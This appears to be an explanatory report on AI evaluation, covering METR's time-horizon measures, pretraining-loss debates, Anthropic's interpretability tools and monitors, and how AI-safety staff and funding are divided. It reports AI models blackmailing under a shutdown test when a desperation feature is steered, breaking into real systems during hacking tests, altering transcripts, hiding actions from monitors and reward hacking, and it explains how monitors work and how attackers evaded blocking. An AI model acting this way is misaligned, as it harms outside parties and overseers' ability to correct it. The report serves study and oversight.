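P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours. The number k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P(t) is 1/2 for any k.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length in the table below. All the numbers are invented.

| Time a person takes | Tasks completed, out of 10 | Fitted curve, with h = 4 and k = 1 |
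|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 7 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 20% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of four hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. It may finish such a task in minutes, but it fails too often to replace a person for half a day. It succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person an hour or less. The curve describes only the kinds of task in the set.

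AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, cites a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By spring 2026 the record was about 14 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of METR's latest update, puts the doubling time on the original graph at four months, which would mean an eightfold increase every year. It says some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

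AISI makes a similar estimate for hacking, but with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and later models exceeded that trend too. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to nearly sixfold.

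### Whether the tasks are still hard enough

METR's original tasks are no longer hard enough for the best models. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of them took people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, its time horizon is longer than the longest tasks, and METR has to extrapolate the curve to task lengths for which it has little data.

In the invented example, with k = 1, a model with a 32-hour horizon would complete 80% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would complete 89%. If there are only ten such tasks, the difference is about one task, so a single lucky success or broken task could double the estimated horizon.

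Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. A task that takes 200 hours is five weeks of full-time work, and METR would need several people to attempt it because some will give up and others will be unusually fast. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the models is becoming more difficult. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Estimating these times is cheaper than measuring them, but it adds another source of error.

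METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are hard enough, but the first may be too hard for now, since a test on which every model scores zero can't show which is closest to succeeding. It is still worth having ready, because AI that can design useful evaluations could do part of METR's job.

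The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and wasn't surprised that models struggled with open-ended work. Companies improve models largely by rewarding them for correct answers, which is easiest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. A time horizon based on such tasks therefore probably overstates how well models do elsewhere. METR found evidence of this even within programming, where about half the code that recent AI agents wrote to pass one standard test wouldn't have been good enough for the software's maintainers.

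Many people who share the graph pay little attention to these limits. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and posts about the graph for often implying that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR has published its own clarifications, including a note on how much its results depend on the choice of statistical model. The measure is still useful for comparing AI models, as long as the tasks can distinguish between them, but it is much weaker evidence about when a particular job will disappear.

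### Two weeks of research on pretraining

METR can publish much faster than any journal. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which included figures OpenAI had kept secret on how well its models predict text after pretraining. He wants companies to use such figures in shared safety standards. METR published an analysis two days later.

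The figures measure perplexity. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. If it always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the probability were one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

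In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February, 7.1 times as fast. This could mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which is what METR most wants to detect.

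The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. In gw's account, the model OpenAI released around March 2026 combined two years of ordinary research, and the company had plenty of spare computing power for the next ones. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but thinks METR was wrong to leave this explanation out and calls the main graph "clickbaity".

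This objection is strong because it affects both parts of the comparison. Two bad years would make the earlier line too flat, and OpenAI's catching up afterwards would make the later line steeper. If the normal rate of improvement were 0.044 a year, twice the measured rate, the speed-up would be about 3.5 times instead of seven. OpenAI's next few models should help show which explanation is right, because progress should slow again if the company was only catching up, and stay fast if AI is accelerating the research.

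On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI's loss curve by publishing the company's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on development. It does not cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could stay within a limit on loss while its finished models became much more capable.

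The next day METR suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from writing more text while they work on a problem. This could explain why the trend in OpenAI's loss had changed when the trends in two broader indexes of AI capability had not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports.

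Within two weeks, OpenAI released the data, METR analysed it, a critic found a serious gap, a competitor added its own figures and METR proposed a further explanation. Even the fastest conference would not have finished finding reviewers in that time. But "seven times faster" is easy to remember, and many people who saw the graph will never see the objection. METR could reduce the damage by adding the catch-up explanation to its original post, where readers of the graph would find it.

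### Software and grants for other researchers

AISI gives away much of the software it uses. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and later that year it published dozens of ready-made tests to use with it. Other teams can therefore concentrate on designing tasks without first writing the code that connects a model to them. Its later tools, all of which are also free, deal with particular problems:

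| Tool | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Inspect Scout | Searching the records of what agents did for cheating and other problems |
| Transect | Following an agent's work step by step and checking an interpretation against the record |
| optstop | Stopping a test once the result is precise enough, and continuing where it is uncertain |
| ControlArena | Running experiments on how to keep an untrustworthy AI from doing harm |

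The tool optstop is useful because long tests are expensive. If a model succeeds in its first 30 attempts at an easy task, the testers will learn very little from another 70, and they could spend the money on a task whose outcome is still uncertain.

AISI also funds outside research. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced grants for 60 projects. New partners had brought the total funding to £27 million, which averages £450,000 per project, or less if AISI has kept some of the money for later rounds. An earlier programme, on protecting society from AI's effects, supported 20 projects, offering up to £200,000 each.

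Inspect may still be among AISI's most valuable contributions, because a team that uses the same software as AISI can repeat a published test much more easily.

### What outsiders can check

Companies still decide how much outsiders learn. The clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason on safety grounds, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one.

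METR handled this about as well as it could. It published its main conclusions about risk freely and listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But that list doesn't let anyone test the conclusions. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used the few remaining points to redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a one-off jump followed by a moderate acceleration fitted quite well. Outsiders can't tell whether that reading is better than METR's without the hidden data.

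Another reason AISI's network result is hard to check is that repeating it would require OpenAI's models with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't get. Irregular's separate tests confirm that GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, but they can't confirm the figures for Zero Energy.

Outsiders have more freedom with open-weight models. In 2026 AISI estimated that the best of these matched the hacking skills of private frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An independent team willing to wait about half a year can therefore study roughly the same abilities without a company's permission. That delay would be tolerable for most scientific questions, but it is too long for a government that wants to know whether next week's release is safe.

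Evaluators can also check one company's findings on another's models. METR repeated a Google DeepMind study of whether models can hide what they are doing from a monitor that reads their reasoning, and found that Claude and GPT also struggled to do this.

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can itself uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the real internet during hacking tests, and found three break-ins to other people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, and that staff found a fourth break-in among them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

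METR now has wide access to investigate those incidents, and AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR for an independent review of the July test. Both arrangements are voluntary. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test new models has some reason to soften its criticism of earlier ones, and a legal right of access would largely remove that reason.

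## Research inside an AI company: interpretability at Anthropic

Outside testers such as AISI and METR mostly judge a model by what it does and writes. Researchers inside an AI company can also record the calculations that produce this behaviour and try to work out what they mean. This field is called interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete account of how its models work. In December 2026 it announced that it now mainly does research that should help with safety within 18 months. Some of the monitors on Claude, the company's AI, already use the team's tools in everyday operation. The team doesn't yet trust these tools as a main defence, and outsiders can check little of the work.

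### What happens inside a model

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. A series of calculations, called layers, changes the list step by step, and the model uses the final list to estimate which word comes next. Researchers call the numbers at each layer activations. Anyone who runs the model can record them, but people can't understand them just by reading them.

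The obvious approach is to study one number, or "neuron", at a time. In an early image model, however, researchers found a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it packs unrelated ones together. Researchers therefore look for combinations of numbers, which they call directions. They multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. With three invented numbers instead of thousands:

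- activations: a = (2, −1, 3)
- direction for some concept: d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- score: 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

Researchers who already know which concept they want to find can train a probe. They record activations from texts with and without the concept, then compute the direction that best separates the two groups. A high score along that direction suggests that the concept is present. If researchers don't know what to look for, they can use dictionary learning, in which a second model learns to rebuild each activation from a few patterns in a very large collection. They call these patterns features and interpret each one by reading the passages that activate it most.

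A feature can appear whenever a text mentions a concept and still have no effect on the model's answer. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the feature while the model is running, which they call steering. In the example above, subtracting 3.6 × d from the activations leaves (−0.16, −1, 0.12), which has a score of zero. If this changes the model's answer, the feature was helping to produce it.

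### Two features for green

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, shows why this test matters. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features, A and B, became active and looked nearly identical, since both responded to the word "green" and to computer code about the colour. The model still answered "Green" when the researchers suppressed Feature A, but it answered "Red" when they suppressed Feature B.

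They then looked at which later features each one influenced. Feature A mostly influenced features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours, while Feature B influenced features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that Feature A should matter when someone asks for the code, and suppressing it did change the model's answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

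The researchers repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a particular question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first and 1 that it always came last, so guessing would average 0.5. Opus did hardly better than guessing, at 0.457, when it had only the passages that activated each feature. Information about later features improved the score to 0.381, and all the information together improved it to 0.355, which would put the right feature second on average in a group of four.

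Anthropic also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. The researchers found several features related to desperation and strengthened each of them. Only one made the model resort to blackmail, and its connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, not just discussing it. A monitor built on any of the other features could have flagged conversations about desperate people but missed cases where the model itself acted on desperation.

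The team asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The whole field warrants caution. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because nobody had corrected for the huge number of comparisons. Probes, dictionary learning and even some tests of cause and effect can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives. The researchers who asked about the colour code did this on a small scale by making a prediction that could have failed.

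### Why the team changed its priorities

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah as one of the first to try systematically to "open the black box and understand all its pieces". Dictionary learning looked like a way to do this, but it loses a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction usually makes the model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The lost information could easily include whatever a safety researcher was looking for.

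In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) acknowledges that a complete account has proved difficult and gives practical reasons for concentrating on something else. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers may therefore need "white-box" methods, which examine activations, as well as "black-box" methods, which use only what the model writes and does.

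Recent incidents also created work for the team. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Investigators can't easily establish the last two without some idea of why the model acted. The team also wants to predict the effects of training. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so that efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

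The case for white-box methods is easy to overstate, because companies haven't always used simpler methods. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI believes its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

Anthropic's interpretability team has given up full decomposition, breaking a network into understandable parts and describing how they all interact, as its main goal. It still does some basic research on how models represent ideas and apply them in new situations, but it now focuses mainly on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing and on finding the causes of misbehaviour after it happens. According to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article on the change, researchers look for causes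 by altering the context, rerunning the model many times, examining its activations and trying to find the components responsible. AI agents have already helped them locate some components connected with alignment problems.

An 18-month limit makes sense for people who expect extremely capable AI within a few years, since a complete theory in 2036 might come too late. But the practical tools may prove inadequate, and nobody would then have the deeper understanding needed to replace them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, so two leading teams have moved away from the ambitious goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about that decision, Neel Nanda of DeepMind said he was influenced in part by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested.

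Some people doubt that the ambitious goal was out of reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, including the one for cats and cars. He blames ordinary flaws in the old image model and weak tools. He reports that in a model with a better design but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability software. Even if he is right about individual neurons, researchers would still have to explain how billions of them work together, but his result is a reason for at least a few people to keep trying.

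### Translating activations into text

Labelling features one at a time is slow, so the team has also built tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present one that works in three steps:

1. A "verbalizer", which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives an activation and writes a description of it.
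2. A "reconstructor", another copy, receives only the description and tries to recreate the original numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies according to how close the recreated numbers are to the original.

The description has to be informative because it is the reconstructor's only input. If an activation contains a sign that the user is a doctor and the verbalizer leaves this out, the reconstructor will tend to reconstruct that part of the activation incorrectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied.

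But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The verbalizer is a language model and good at producing plausible prose, so it may add details that aren't in the activation, and these can persist through training if they do little harm to the reconstruction. In principle, the two copies could also come to use phrases in ways that differ from their ordinary meaning. A researcher who reads "the model suspects a test" therefore needs other evidence to confirm it.

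The team followed up such leads when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output, and the researchers checked these cases with other methods. In a separate trial, they had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the translation tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing that model's training data. This is encouraging, though a fault planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

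Another tool, the J-lens, lists the concepts present at a particular layer. It does this by averaging Jacobians over many positions in many texts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, largely ignores the clusters that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. This version recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Without the filter, a reader could mistake some of the noise for the model's thoughts.

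### Monitoring Claude in everyday use

According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in actual use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Sina (新浪网) adds that they can catch problems that black-box monitoring misses and warn people when a model's internal reasoning looks abnormal.

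Probes are useful for monitoring because they take little extra computation: the model already calculates its activations, and a probe only scores them against a direction. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect when a model is cheating on its task. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by an AI reviewer, further automated investigation and finally people.

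Accuracy figures are public for a different Anthropic monitor, which has Claude review its own conversations instead of examining activations. The Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that after each reply, a hidden instruction has Claude judge whether the user's request was harmful. This adds less than 2% to the computing required. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor caught 78% of violations, and 94% of the most serious ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent conversations.

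Because nearly all conversations are innocent, even a 1% error rate can make most flags wrong. If one in every thousand conversations is harmful, then among a million the monitor would catch 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct. Anthropic deals with this by grouping the flags by customer every night and passing on accounts with several serious ones. It also keeps the monitor in the background. When the company tried using it to block attacks as they happened, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a block and try again.

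These percentages are weak evidence of how well white-box monitors work. A harmful request appears in the text, so people can read a sample of conversations and count how many the monitor missed. But nobody has a reliable list of the times Claude planned something without writing it down. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and measure how often a monitor detects it, but the result may not hold for a model that learned to misbehave another way.

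### What outsiders get to see

Anthropic's interpretability team produces working tools as well as papers, while a university group studying the same questions would mainly produce papers. A tool that catches bad behaviour in a new model is useful even if nobody outside the company hears of it. The team has access to the activations of the strongest Claude models and knows how the company trained them. It can also find out quickly whether a method works on a real problem, which academics studying small models often can't.

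Anthropic decides what to publish, which is the disadvantage here, as with METR's study of the company's progress. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a report with every model release, a risk report every three to six months and, increasingly, separate reports in between. It leaves out the names of the organisations Anthropic's models had affected, along with some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Internal documents are sometimes published later in revised form. For example, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from something he had written for colleagues a month earlier.

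Some of the research is quite open. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and academia, and appeared in a journal. The code for the translation tool and the improved J-lens is public, with versions for models that anyone can download. Other researchers can therefore check whether the methods work in general, but not what Anthropic found inside Claude, because the company doesn't release Claude's weights.

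Even investigators whom a company invites in may be unable to examine its model's internals. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Henry says that their evidence consisted mostly of about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and that the agents had altered roughly 7% of those METR evaluated. The main model was no longer available to anyone, including OpenAI's own researchers. Henry concludes that its internals went unread, which doesn't mean that reading them was impossible. But he also quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques work poorly on long tasks carried out by agents, so access might not have revealed much.

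In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Some researchers outside the AI companies are also trying to build tools for examining AIs. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an AI that answers questions about other AIs, such as whether one has an aim it wouldn't disclose. Transluce published the detailed plan before carrying it out, so outsiders can later see what it changed or abandoned.

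### Whether to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the companies' employees. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He himself played down the risks for years because he loved his work, and he now calls this motivated reasoning. He quotes Jacob Coxon's account of colleagues at Anthropic who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own part of it as safe as possible.

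Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. This is a particularly strong reason for interpretability researchers to work inside a company. A lawyer can draft AI rules anywhere, but someone who wants to know why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project needs access to its activations. If the researchers best able to find out all resigned, Anthropic would probably keep training models while knowing less about what was wrong with them. Insiders may also influence decisions. Anthropic recently delayed a training run partly to improve alignment, though it isn't public who argued for the delay.

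But a good monitor can speed up the race as well as make it safer, because it gives a company the confidence to release a stronger model. Researchers rarely control which of these happens. Those who stay could at least decide in advance what finding should stop a release, and leave if the company released the model anyway.

How much research inside the company can achieve also depends on how hard the problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond that reach. Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. People who agree with him about the danger can still disagree about whether Anthropic is a good place to work on it.

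Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he hopes to raise billions. He is recruiting, so he benefits if people take his advice, just as the companies benefit if they stay. The bigger difficulty is scale, since $200 million is about 1% of what the leading AI company was earning per year by the end of 2025. A safe design might arrive too late, or be too weak to compete with what the companies have built by then.

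Others have left without joining a rival developer. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, quit the industry. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. At METR he can stay close to the strongest models without working for their developer, though he will depend on the companies for access. If Anthropic keeps its promise to embedded evaluators, more people could do the same. For now, working at Anthropic is still the surest way to study what happens inside its best models.

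## How organisations and funders divide staff and money

Organisations and funders decide where more than a thousand people and, in 2026, nearly $2 billion can do the most good. Among people who work on AI policy, researchers seem to outnumber advocates by between two and five to one. In a February 2026 survey, leaders in the field ranked advocacy and policy work first among the areas that should get more resources. They may well be right, but the best-known number in the argument comes from the head of an advocacy group that was running out of money.

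### Inside MIRI and other organisations

When MIRI appealed for donations in late 2025, it expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, divided into three fairly similar parts:

| | Staff | Other costs | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million | 40% |
| Operations | $1.3 million | $1.2 million | $2.6 million | 32% |
| Research | $2.1 million | $0.2 million | $2.3 million | 28% |

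The labels could mislead a donor. "Outreach" covers MIRI's communications, but "research" is largely the governance team, which drafted the treaty and also talks to policymakers. A donor who funded research hoping to make AI systems safer would mostly be paying for work on how to stop companies from building them.

MIRI spends almost the same on staff for outreach and research, but outreach costs more overall because of purchases such as advertising. If MIRI divided the cost of operations, which supports both, in proportion to their size, outreach would account for 58% of the budget and research for 42%. These figures are projections from before the year began, with a top estimate of over $10 million, so the actual split may have been quite different by the time of the November advertising campaign.

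The Center for AI Safety has kept a broader mix of work. Its review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024), divides that work into research, field-building and advocacy. The research included "circuit breakers", a technique that interrupts a model when it starts to produce dangerous output. The Center's lobbying arm has recently concentrated on the security of AI chips. One outside estimate, explained in the next part, gives the Center five technical staff and five advocates, but it has no category for field-building, one of the three kinds of work the Center lists.

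Other organisations mostly do one thing. METR, a testing charity, spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's page of its tax data, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That is about as much as MIRI planned to spend on its campaign, treaty work and administration combined. METR took in $13.6 million that year, nearly all from donations. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, is becoming less specialised. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it plans a larger presence in Washington and wants its training programmes to prepare people for careers other than research and policy.

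### Counting the people

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE equals one person working full-time. Technical staff study and test AI systems, and the rest work on policy, governance, advocacy and similar subjects.

McAleese found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, and then visited their websites. He used staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work to make an "intuitive guess" at the number of staff at each organisation. For large companies, he tried to estimate how many people were on full-time safety teams. His estimates were 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind, though one reader thought DeepMind's team already had more than 40.

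Readers found both overcounting and undercounting in McAleese's figures. One noticed that he had listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 people. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, which has 25 FTEs in the table, commented on another copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was about the risks of very powerful AI. But McAleese counted people at organisations known for AI safety, so he missed academics who work on the subject without using the name. He also listed five FTEs for MIRI, but its communications team alone had about seven. The undercounting is probably the larger problem. One reader calculated from McAleese's revisions that the true technical figure could be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people.

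The growth rates are even less reliable. McAleese reports that technical staff have increased by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%, but he calculated past totals by assuming that each organisation had always been its present size. His estimate therefore gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

For the question of how the field divides its effort, his labels matter more than his totals. The non-technical table lists 489 FTEs:

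| Label | FTEs | Largest organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 223 | European AI Office (50), GovAI (40) |
| Research | 161 | Leverhulme Centre (25), CSET (20) |
| Advocacy | 79 | PauseAI (20), The Future Society (18) |
| Forecasting | 20 | Epoch AI (20) |
| Whistleblower support and watchdogs | 6 | The AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |

Advocacy makes up 16% of this total. The ratio of researchers to advocates is two to one if research includes only the 161 FTEs labelled "research", and almost five to one if it also includes those labelled "governance". Neither ratio is obviously right, because the governance category includes both GovAI, which does mostly research, and the European AI Office, which enforces the law.

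McAleese also gives each organisation a single label for all its non-technical staff. He labels the AI Futures Project as advocacy, though it spends much of its time on forecasts and scenarios, and Epoch AI as forecasting. He labels Encode AI, which sponsored an AI safety bill in California, as governance. Relabelling a few organisations like these wouldn't change the overall picture much, but someone could easily choose labels to make advocacy look neglected or not.

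There seems to be no newer count, and this one must be badly out of date. Organisers of AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field. Many won't find a job in the field, but even the minority who do would change the numbers considerably.

### Who pays, and for what

Money is easier to count than people, though not by much. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by an online grant-making platform that is itself one of the funders, gives these estimates as of 1 November:

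| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical research, security, training, new organisations |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biological and cyber defences, safe models, young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advising wealthy donors on grants |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
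| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Work in Asia and Europe, international cooperation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Extinction risk, including ways to restrict AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Projects that its part-time evaluators choose |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |
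| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mostly individuals and new projects |

The columns add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, provides 72% of the first total and 54% of the second. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Part of the 2026 total is planned funding. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and democracy. Manifund had to guess the OpenAI Foundation's figure from grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising. The foundation still hadn't published a list of those grants by November.

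By mid-October, Coefficient's public database showed $287 million of grants for 2026 from the two funds that Manifund counts. The database omitted three large grants announced elsewhere: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. Including them brings the total to at least $527 million, just over half of what Coefficient planned for the year. The rest may be late, private or not yet decided.

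Some money also appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, gave about $2 million to Lightcone Commons and $0.9 million to its own successor. Manifund thinks double counting doesn't change the overall picture much, and the examples it gives are small beside $1.85 billion. The table's omissions are a larger problem. It leaves out most of the money that AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff, and Nvidia's promise of computing power worth $250 million over five years.

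Applicants have fewer independent funders than the table suggests. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying the rest. Both men are backing Lightcone Commons too. Its evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, so leading applicants and the people advising on grants sometimes belong to the same small group.

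Funders differ in the size of their grants. Coefficient's averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, while BlueDot's 1,276 grants have averaged about $7,200, which might cover travel or a few weeks of work. BlueDot has also taken over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. In September 2026, Coefficient launched a programme that offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million as their new organisations grow.

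It is much harder to tell how much of this money pays for advocacy, since funders often keep political grants private. In a 2025 report for Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens estimated that implementation work, including communication and drafting laws, gets less than 10% as much money as research, though he says he didn't seriously try to measure the split. Advocacy spending can't be calculated by subtracting research from Coefficient's published total either, because Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, which is more than its database shows for its entire AI fund.

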